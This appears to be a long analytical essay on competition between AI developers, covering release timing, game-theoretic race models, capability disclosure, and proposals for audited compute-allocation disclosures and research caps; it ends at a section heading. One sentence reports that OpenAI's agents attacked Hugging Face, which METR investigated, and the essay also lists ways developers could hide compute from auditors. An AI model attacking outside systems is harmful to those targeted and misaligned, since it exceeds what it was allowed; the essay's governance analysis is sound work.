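On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the data behind Epoch AI's count of 17, Opus 4.6 scored 155.6, beating the previous record of 154.7, but it held the record for less than a day because GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9.

This looks like strategic timing. A company with a finished model can release it almost immediately, and it may hear of a rival's plans through customers, cloud providers or the press. Launching on the same day denies the rival a few weeks as the undisputed leader. Timing can also give one company the lead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported Anthropic's model in first place while Artificial Analysis was still testing OpenAI's.

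Coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. Of the 17 record-setting models, 12 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google, which makes 66 pairs of models from different developers. The period had about 594 weekdays. If each company had picked weekdays at random, the chance of at least one shared date would be about 1 − e^(−66/594), or 11 percent. If they had released models only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, the chance would be about 17 percent.

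Shared release dates are even more common among models that set no record. From January to mid-August 2026, Epoch AI's data include six days on which two developers released models. The February 5 record is uncertain, because Opus 4.6 scores 0.1 points below the previous leader in the September data.

Company calendars from January could show whether OpenAI and Anthropic each chose February 5 before knowing of the other's plans, which would make the shared date a coincidence. But even proof that they timed their launches strategically would not show that they were racing, because a company can move the launch of a finished, fully tested model by three days to compete for attention without developing anything faster.

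### Telling reaction from common causes

The main obstacle to measuring racing is that cheaper chips and new ideas can speed up every developer at once. Suppose developers A and B each improve by 10 points a year until a new generation of chips lets both improve by 14. A gets the chips in March and B gets them in May. On a chart, B speeds up two months after A, as if reacting to A, but the new chips would have sped B up even if A had shut down in April.

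Something similar probably happened in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived that September. It also finds that progress on METR's measurements sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Some developers may have copied o1 because they feared OpenAI, but a developer without that fear would also have adopted a method that worked so well.

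A study could separate the two explanations by collecting rivals' dated internal decisions from the month before and the month after one developer's surprise release. The most useful records would be planned launch dates, testing schedules, chip orders and staff assignments. The study would also need a comparison group that had access to the same chips and ideas but did not compete with the newly released model, such as robotics teams at the same companies.

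Suppose that a company plans to launch a model on June 30 after eight weeks of testing. A rival releases a surprisingly strong model on May 1. Within a week, the company moves its launch to June 2 and cuts testing to four weeks. Over the same period, the robotics teams bring their launches forward by one week on average because of better chips. The estimated reaction is the company's four-week shift minus that one week, or three weeks.

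The result would be more convincing if the company made its first decisions within days, before it had time to learn the rival's methods. It would also be more convincing if the company slowed down when a rival suffered a setback, as in the earlier test for chip purchases.

Real surprises may be hard to find. Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning implied, with 90 percent confidence, a top score of at most about 139 in mid-December 2024, but o1 scored almost 143. Every record since has fallen within the expected range of the newer trend. This is partly because Epoch AI fitted that trend to the same models, but it still suggests that large surprises in capability are rare. Unexpected release dates might offer more cases.

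In a laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to answer an unsafe move with another. No new chips or ideas arrived during the game, so the experiment avoids the problem of common causes. However, the rival's moves were not random surprises.

Evidence from real companies mostly consists of single episodes with no comparison group, such as Google's "code red" over ChatGPT. A more recent example involves prices. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (units of text) that customers send to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that it returns. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, which were 20 percent lower than its predecessor's. Falling costs could explain why both companies cut their prices, but they do not easily explain an exact match, so OpenAI probably had Anthropic's prices in mind.

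Fable 5.2 itself cannot have been a reaction to Google's latest models, although the Hindustan Times article calls it a "resounding response" to them. Google's models had come out only shortly before, and if a large training run takes about three months, Anthropic must have begun training before it saw them. It could still have changed the launch date, the price or the last weeks of testing in response, and a study would need dated records of those decisions. Because there are only a handful of leading developers and few real surprises, even complete records would probably reveal only large reactions.

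## Does disclosure calm a race or speed it up?

A developer with a strong unreleased model could tell its rivals how capable the model is, whether it plans to train a stronger one, how it keeps the model safe, or how it made the model so capable. Each disclosure would affect a rival differently.

Suppose developer A is ahead of developer B, and B does not know by how much. If A discloses its capability level, B learns the size of the gap but nothing that would help close it. B may decide it cannot win and stop cutting corners, or find that it is closer than it thought and hurry. If A discloses that it has stopped training stronger models, B learns that it can wait without falling further behind. B can then stop too, or use the time to catch up.

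If A publishes its safety methods, B can make its own models safer without slowing down, though it may use part of the safety gain to move faster, as the labs in Gan's model do. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because a firm gives up less growth by staying within what safety research can handle. Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole race, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. In both models, sharing safety methods should reduce the danger, but by less than one might expect if the firms race.

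When lab A publishes capability findings, rival lab B can advance faster even if it tries no harder. In Gan's model, labs stop racing if all of them publish every finding immediately, since none can then get ahead. If A publishes only some of its findings, B moves closer but A still has a lead to defend. Whether this calms the race or speeds it up then depends on how rivals behave when they know they are close.

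### When rivals learn how strong they are

Emery-Xu and colleagues study this question by adding luck to a two-team version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Performance is still capability minus safety, and µ is still the highest possible capability. The chance that one rival beats the other is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time.

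Each rival may know neither developer's capability, only its own, or both. A disclosure policy would move rivals from knowing only their own to knowing both. Rivals who learn that they are far apart will compete less, while those who learn that they are close will compete harder.

If two rivals know that they are equally capable, each expects to win half the time. A rival that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by mε/4. Winning rather than losing is worth its enmity times the safety level, s, that both have chosen. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it wins, which costs it ε/2. These effects balance at

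s = 2 / (m × enmity),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster when both rivals know the gap between them. The figures come from solving the model's equations with enmity set to 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Equally capable | One ahead by 0.5 | One ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |

At a decisiveness of 5, the race is fairly safe if rivals learn that one of them is ahead by 1. The leader can choose complete safety and still usually win, and most of the remaining danger comes from the small chance that the trailing developer wins with a carelessly built system. If rivals learn instead that they are level, each cuts its safety to 44 percent.

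Publishing capability findings can therefore be more dangerous than publishing a test score. If A is ahead by 1 and publishes enough for B to close half the gap, the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 41 percent. If A had published only its score, the gap would have stayed at 1.

### How decisiveness tips the balance

Secrecy is dangerous mainly when both developers are weak, and public knowledge mainly when they are close in capability. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful. Their safety rises from 22 percent at a decisiveness of 10 to 44 percent at 5 and 100 percent at 2. Rivals who have to guess each other's capability change their behaviour more slowly. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is safer below a decisiveness of 6 and private knowledge is safer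 above it.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include luck. In this example, its formulas give a 49.5 percent chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private. If µ is 2, the chance is 38 percent when capabilities are public and 30 percent when they are private.

As in the older model, rivals who know nobody's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as rivals who know only their own. This is not a realistic policy option, because a regulator cannot keep developers from knowing how good their own models are.

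Applying the model to AI requires knowing how decisive the competition is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one, and low when developers have to search widely for an idea that works. By that reasoning, a contest to train larger versions of today's models would be quite decisive, so disclosing capability levels would be riskier. A contest to find a new training method would be less decisive.

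Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is better early in a race and private knowledge near the end. This rule would be hard to follow, since developers may not agree on when a race is near its end.

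### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Public capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

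Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private capabilities and suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the case is at least as much about false disclosure, which their model does not include. In the model, a rival knows either the truth or only the range of possibilities. A boast that nobody can check may be worse than either, because it frightens a rival without proving that the rival should give up. An AI developer could have a similar effect by hinting at a powerful unreleased AI system.

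When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, it disclosed its progress in a way that anyone could check. The American government gave its own delayed programme new priority and launched a satellite within four months. This fits the prediction that rivals hurry when they learn they are close, although Sputnik also changed American beliefs about what was possible.

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. Both outcomes have other good explanations. South Africa had no obvious rival ready to race it, and members of the treaty receive civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they build weapons. The four cases show that each combination in the model is possible, but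 they are too few and too different to test the model.

Developers can also choose what to disclose, which Emery-Xu and colleagues leave to future work. A developer with a large lead has reason to reveal it, because its rivals may then give up, while one with a small lead has reason to keep it private. If only large leads became public, voluntary disclosure would look safer than a rule that made every developer disclose.

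### When rivals can see each other stop

The rivals in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, without being able to react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can respond to each other. Both develop their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the more advanced technology further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

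Suppose that each extra month of development raises a firm's profits by 2 percent from then on, but also carries a hazard, which is the chance of losing all future profits. The hazard starts at 0.5 percent a month and doubles every year. If the firm's rival has already stopped, the firm should continue as long as the gain is larger than the hazard. After two years the hazard reaches 2 percent, and the firm should stop.

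If firms can observe each other perfectly, no equilibrium continues past this point. Fudenberg and Koh prove it by working backwards:

1. If only one firm is still developing after two years, it loses by continuing, so it stops.
2. If both are still developing and A stops, B sees this immediately. B is now the only firm left, so it stops too.
3. A therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. The best it could hope for by continuing is that B stands still, and even then the hazard would outweigh the gain. So A stops.

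Each firm can stop without fear because it knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to go on. The argument also works with more than two firms.

In this example, a firm without a rival would also stop after two years, so perfect observation completely removes the racing. In other versions of the model, the firms may go slightly further than a lone firm would. In one version, where better technology lowers production costs, a lone firm stops after 0.51 units of time and two competing firms stop by 0.59 at the latest.

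Two firms might still prefer to stop earlier together. If a month of one firm's progress also cuts the other's profits by 1 percent, joint progress raises each firm's profits by only 1 percent a month. Both would then do best to stop after one year, when the hazard reaches 1 percent. Perfect observation alone would not be enough to make them stop then, because each gains by continuing after the other has stopped.

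Observation also has no effect if the hazard never grows as large as the gain from further development, because both firms then want to continue regardless of what the other does.

Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to AI companies. The first is that a company that stops cannot start again, though real companies can. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the two-year limit no longer holds if companies can resume. Rivals could use the threat of resuming to sustain a longer race or to enforce an earlier stop. The second is that the model includes only the hazard of developing stronger systems. If a finished system stays dangerous, stopping does not end the danger, so a company has reason to stop only if further development would make the hazard grow fast enough, however high the hazard already is.

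### When news of a stop travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During this detection lag, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger from its rival's work.

The technology in the numerical example is very dangerous. If time is measured in years, the hazard rate is 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, while its rival's development lowers them at 25 percent. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. Both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop.

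Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing until disaster is worth 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival races on for ever gets only 0.74. If the lag averages more than 15 years, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The general formula for this critical lag is

(hazard − own gain + loss from rival's progress) / (discount rate × own gain),

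which gives (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15.

No AI developer could expect to hide a halt in training for anywhere near 15 years. The critical lag is this long because racing is so bad in this example that even the 6 percent chance that the news arrives before a disaster at that lag makes stopping as good as racing. The critical lag falls to 7 years if the technology is less dangerous, with a hazard of 60 percent, and to 7.5 years if the firms are less patient, with a discount rate of 20 percent.

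A long lag in news makes racing until disaster possible but not certain, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

If the detection lag is shorter than the critical value, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may go too far before stopping. Each wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gets ahead during the lag. This advantage is small when the lag is short, while both firms lose heavily by racing on. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the lag is short enough, the overshoot is on average at most roughly proportional to it.

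### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed. Their rivals might still doubt that they would actually pause. Fudenberg and Koh model such doubt by supposing that each firm may be irrational, in which case it never stops. In their model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

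Two rational firms can then stop in two ways. They can stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of two years, there are three zones:

- **Low trust, below 8.7 percent.** Neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium, and a disaster is certain.
- **Intermediate trust, from 8.7 to 17.4 percent.** Both firms may stop at once or both may race until disaster. Neither would stop first on its own.
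- **High trust, above 17.4 percent.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival is likely to hold out, so two rational firms are less likely to race for ever. The chance falls quickly as trust rises.

These thresholds are low because a disaster is almost certain if nobody stops, so a firm has little to lose by trusting its rival. With a less dangerous technology, the firms would need more trust.

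As detection gets faster, it can first eliminate early stopping and then restore it. The table shows why for a firm that believes its rival has an 8.3 percent chance of being rational. The values are in years of current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average lag | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
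| 2 years | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

A firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped keeps racing past the agreed date until it gets that proof. With a four-year lag, waiting is too dangerous, so the firm does better to stop on the agreed date. With a two-year lag, waiting is the better choice. But if both firms wait, neither ever gets proof, because neither stops first. Stopping first doesn't solve the problem either, because it is worth only 0.95, which is less than racing.

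With a six-month lag, waiting for proof is even more attractive, so the firms still cannot agree to stop together. But if one firm stops, its rival now finds out soon enough to make stopping first slightly better than racing, and a rational rival will then stop too. At this level of trust, stopping together fails once the lag drops below about 28 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 7 months, so every equilibrium between those two lags ends in disaster.

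A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it makes waiting for proof easier without making it safe to go first. But this happens only within a narrow range of trust. A firm that gave its rival a 50 percent chance of being rational would be in the high zone at every lag in the table.

Even very fast detection cannot fully replace trust. With a one-month detection lag, the chance that two rational firms race until disaster is guaranteed to be at most 38 percent if trust is 8.3 percent, and at most 0.3 percent if trust is 50 percent. If one of the firms really is irrational, it never stops, and disclosure does not prevent the disaster.

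### Does information raise the danger?

Armstrong and colleagues showed that information can make a race more dangerous, while *Racing to Ruin* shows that it can end one. Both results can hold because the models differ in what developers learn and what they can do about it. In the Armstrong model, developers learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their level of safety once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Racing to Ruin*, developers learn what their rivals have done and can respond.

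The two equally capable rivals in the example could both do better if each could respond to the other's cuts in safety. At a decisiveness of 5 and an enmity of 0.9, each cuts its safety to 44 percent and expects a payoff of 0.24, whereas each would get 0.55 if both were completely safe. If each could see the other's safety level and match any cut immediately, neither could gain a lead by cutting. Both could then stay completely safe, and knowing that they were close in capability would do no harm.

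In *Racing to Ruin*, the effect is the opposite when news travels slowly. A firm that stops cannot count on its rivals to respond in time, so its position is much like that of a developer that chooses only once.

Real disclosures often reveal several things at once. A company that announces a pause because its latest model is dangerous also reveals that the model is very capable. Rivals may slow down because of the pause or speed up because of the capability. The announcement is more likely to calm the race if rivals can confirm that the company has stopped.

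Capability disclosures can also help rivals observe each other's speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms release their models long after building them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can gain a larger lead before its rival notices. A single test score can show a rival only the size of the gap, but regular and prompt scores that include unreleased models can also show whether a developer is keeping to a slower pace, so the rival can respond while the gap is still small.

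## Can outsiders check what a developer uses its compute for?

A developer that decides to speed up moves chips to research months before its models improve, so rivals who could see the move would learn of the decision sooner than from test scores. Developers mostly keep their compute allocation figures private. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that developers publish these figures regularly and let an independent auditor check them, a system they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

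### From a log entry to a published share

Under the proposal, each company logs every job that runs on its chips. An entry lists the type of chip, the hours used, the dates and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it also identifies the code and data. For a job that runs a finished model, it includes the model's name, the amount of text and usually a transcript. The company also records links between jobs, so an auditor can trace an experiment back to the AI agent that started it.

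The company then converts all its chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 50,000 new chips for capability research and 100,000 old ones for customers. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 50 percent of the company's compute. If it counts as three, research takes 60 percent. Both ratios may be defensible, because a new chip's advantage depends on the type of work. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

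AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spares, chips that are down and new racks not yet in use.

Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute used by all such projects actually went to capability research, the sample would have a 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, chance of missing it entirely. But a misleading description could still hide a project in the sample, so an auditor would need to compare the descriptions with the code.

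Fortnightly figures on compute use would help outsiders judge whether developers react to each other. If a developer moved many of its chips to research within two weeks of a rival's surprise release, that would be better evidence of racing than a release date. A high share of compute spent on research would still be weak evidence by itself.

### An example disclosure

Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's disclosure before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The last column lists one way to misreport each category.

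| Use of compute | Before | After | How a company could misreport it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | Leave out experiments on chips that belong to someone else |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | Count its own researchers' use as customer use |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | Label a capability project as safety work |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | Reuse the classifiers' output to train new models |
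| Idle | 7% | 7% | Run experiments on chips it reports as spare |

The shares add up to 98 percent before the change and 99 percent after it. The remainder appears to be customer use that the company later trains its models on. Adding it to capability research gives 66 percent before the change and 20 percent after it, the totals Dean and Larsen use to compare the two cases.

False entries that list busy chips as idle would be easier to catch than some others, because a busy chip uses far more electricity than an idle one and power readings could reveal the difference. Hiding experiments this way matters more when a company has promised to limit its research. Secretly using the idle 7 percent would increase a research share of 64 percent by only about a ninth, but a share of 15 percent by nearly half.

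Customer use is harder to check. Some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their text, so the log would show how much compute they used but not what for. A company could run its own research through such an account. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also warns that a publicly sold model could do AI research outside the company, which could then bring the results in-house. An auditor could look for accounts that use a lot of compute and pay little for it, although free users would make this comparison less reliable.

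The log would link each safeguard classifier to the jobs it monitors, so an auditor could ask why monitoring had grown faster than use. "Other research" is probably the easiest category to inflate without lying, because the boundary between safety and capability work is unclear.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could work against a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported a research share of 15 percent might be using 21 percent on research.

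### What would a 15 percent cap achieve?

If outsiders could trust a company's figures on its compute use, the company could credibly promise to limit its capability research, or a government could require such a limit. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

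Gan chose his assumptions for a different purpose, but they allow two rough checks on this estimate. The first is how long a capped company would take to regain its old level of research compute. Cutting research from 64 to 15 percent of total compute leaves the company with less than a quarter of its research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of the larger total will match the original amount after 12.6 months, or after 25 months if the total doubles only once a year.

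The other check uses Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period, which also allows for diminishing returns to research compute. The period lasts 16.6 months at a share of 64 percent and 25.4 months at 15 percent, so the cap adds about nine months. If the company cheats and uses 21 percent, the delay falls to about six and a half months. A year is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it depends on these assumptions.

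Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". They think a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable system. Lifland, who argues for the disclosures but does not defend a particular cap, describes his confidence as "medium".

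The cap is looser than the one the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. That proposal would have required companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Regulators would have adjusted these minimums after measuring how fast capabilities were advancing.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a fixed limit on a company's total research compute. Auditors would then have less need to separate safety from capability research, but the two would compete for the same limited compute. Unlike a percentage cap, a fixed limit does not rise when the company buys more chips. Under a 15 percent cap, a company that doubled its compute could double its capability research.

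### What do developers have to disclose now?

Existing rules mostly concern individual models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. By Denain and Wu's method, a training run of that size costs about $22 million. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission and, on request, give its AI Office details of the training compute.

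Officials can learn from this how large a training run was, but not how much other research the developer did. Since final training runs account for only a small part of research spending, the figure could leave out most of what a regulator would need to judge the developer's speed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project uses on the way to its final system. It also notes that two models may differ only by a little extra training, and suggests that regulators may want to set rules for developers or families of models rather than individual models. A rule for the whole developer would come closer to revealing how much of its compute goes to research.

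Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to disclose how they divide their compute. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and send state officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

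Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they make public, including training compute. A good score shows that a company has published information but not that the information is correct, and a company can refuse to publish.

| Source | What it shows about compute | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The compute used to train a model | The AI Office, on request |
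| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No breakdown of how the developer uses its compute | The public and state officials see safety information |
| Transparency scores | Whether the developer has published certain figures | The public |
| Stock market filings | Sometimes, total spending on research compute | The public |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly the whole breakdown, if the company allows it | The evaluators, and the public if the company agrees |

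Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including their disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, because the law punishes false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on compute. They therefore want to move the figures into financial disclosures, or into new rules with stronger penalties, as soon as possible. They expect legal liability would lead chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully themselves.

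### Evaluators inside the company

When Amodei called for the industry to slow down, he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much of the access that employees have. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. With the right access, these evaluators could check a compute disclosure much more thoroughly than someone who sees only the published shares. They could open the log, compare a project's description with its code, and ask an engineer why a supposed safety experiment needed 10,000 chips.

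Lifland divides the auditor's task into confirming that the compute it can see is allocated as the company claims, and confirming that the company has no other compute. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do the first, but they may be no better than anyone else at the second, because a company hiding a data centre would not give them access to it.

A developer may also withdraw this access when it matters most. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's August proposals, one reader objected that the only demonstrated example of such access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary. A company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then restrict access once an audit threatens to delay a training run. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to access and can arrive unannounced. A similar right would solve this problem, but a third reader estimated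 that the United States would need four to six years to pass and implement such rules. Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

Outside investigations can also be expensive, and auditors may rely on the developer to pay for them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, paid for by OpenAI, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor that depends on a developer for resources may hesitate to ask for more, though this case does not show that METR softened its findings. Stan also reports that California has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. That would be at least a year after the date Dean and Larsen propose for their cap.

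### Would the figures give away secrets?

Rivals who saw a sudden rise in a developer's research compute might infer that a large training run had begun and speed up in response. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide how much capacity they have left for customers.

However, the shares would not reveal any methods. Anthropic has already published the share of its research compute that went to safety work in one week of July, so some of these figures are evidently not too sensitive to release. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, as long as an independent auditor verifies the allocation. The auditor could then tell the public only whether a company had stayed under its cap. This would protect more secrets, but rivals could no longer see a company speed up or slow down within its cap.

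### Chips outside the company's own log

The result of an audit can depend heavily on whether it counts the compute that cloud companies use to run a developer's models, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer uses 60,000 of its own chips for capability research and 40,000 to serve customers, while a cloud company uses another 50,000 to run the developer's models. The research share is 60 percent without the cloud company's chips and 40 percent with them.

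A company could also deliberately move research to a partner's chips, or pay to use another developer's models for it. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside compute among the most worrying ways around their system, partly because a company can do it without lying outright. They recommend that each company state that it is not doing this. Auditors could compare that statement with the company's bills and cloud providers' records, though a partner abroad might refuse to cooperate.

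Hidden compute would undermine most other limits on AI development too. For example, the AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule sets no limit on compute, but as Lifland points out, an auditor can't enforce the delay without knowing that no unmonitored chips are running newer models. The difficulty of finding hidden chips is therefore a better reason to inspect data centres than to choose a different kind of limit.

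A limit on only the riskiest automated research, like the one the Institute for Progress proposes, might need even more detailed inspection than a cap on all capability research. It would allow more useful work, but an auditor would have to tell risky capability projects from harmless ones, as well as capability research from safety research. Fist and colleagues call for more public visibility into automated research and better verification technology, both of which would help with either approach.

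### Faster progress within a cap

A company under a cap has a strong reason to get more from each chip. If better methods let it learn three times as much from an experiment, a 15 percent share of its compute would achieve what 45 percent did before, and the disclosure would show no change. AI agents could make such gains possible by choosing better experiments or finding bugs before a run starts.

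The cap would also slow the search for better methods, since researchers need compute to test them. Lifland considers this a major advantage over rules that only delay large training runs. Under such rules, a company could keep improving its methods while it waited, then make a sudden jump when it received permission to train. Rivals could also steal the unused improvements. A cap on all capability research would reduce this build-up but not eliminate it. Regulators would therefore still need to measure capabilities, including those of unreleased models, and lower the cap if progress remained too fast.

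### Checks between countries that do not trust each other

An American auditor can read logs, question staff and rely on courts to punish fraud, but a foreign government would have much less reason to trust the auditor's findings. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the split between training and running models, would not be enough for an international agreement. A country that suspected cheating would want evidence about individual computing jobs, but its rival would be reluctant to reveal their contents.

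Researchers are developing tools to verify AI workloads while keeping code and data confidential. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that these tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers, which would make the treaty much cheaper to accept.

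## Could rivals slow down without an enforced agreement?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side speeds up even if it is certain the other is going slowly, so an agreement to slow down needs inspectors and penalties. In a coordination game, each side goes slowly as long as it expects the other to do the same, so a promise that both believe may be enough.

### How danger changes the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same rules can produce either game. Two countries each choose a slow pace or a fast one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A slow country facing a fast one has a smaller chance, x. If either goes fast, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

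Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. If the harm from the danger is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the country's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| Danger costs 1 | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slowly** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Go fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger costs 4, the table changes.

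| Danger costs 4 | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Go slowly** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Go fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country now does better by going slowly if its rival is slow, but it still does better by going fast if its rival is fast. Speeding up against a slow rival raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 75 percent. This gain is worth 2, a quarter of the difference between the payoffs for coming first (10) and second (2). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

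In both tables, a country gains nothing by going slowly if its rival goes fast, because one fast country is enough to cause the full harm in the model. If everyone lost 4 when one country went fast and 7 when both did, going slowly would be better whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

Rivals who face each other repeatedly can also keep each other slow by threatening to retaliate. Suppose the danger counts as a loss of 1, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Until it arrives, each country earns 1 a round if both go slowly and 0.5 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it earns 2 and the other earns nothing. Each threatens to go fast forever if the other does so once. Under the formulas of Abraham and colleagues, going slowly is worth 15 and cheating is worth 11, so the threat works. If the chance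 of AGI arriving in each round is 50 percent, going slowly is worth 7 and cheating is worth 7.25. A threat of future retaliation therefore stops deterring rivals who think the race is nearly over.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) also notes that retaliation and reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a coordination game. It adds that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a coordination game. Someone who is unsure which game developers are playing could therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma, accepting inspections and penalties that might prove unnecessary.

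### Which game fits AI?

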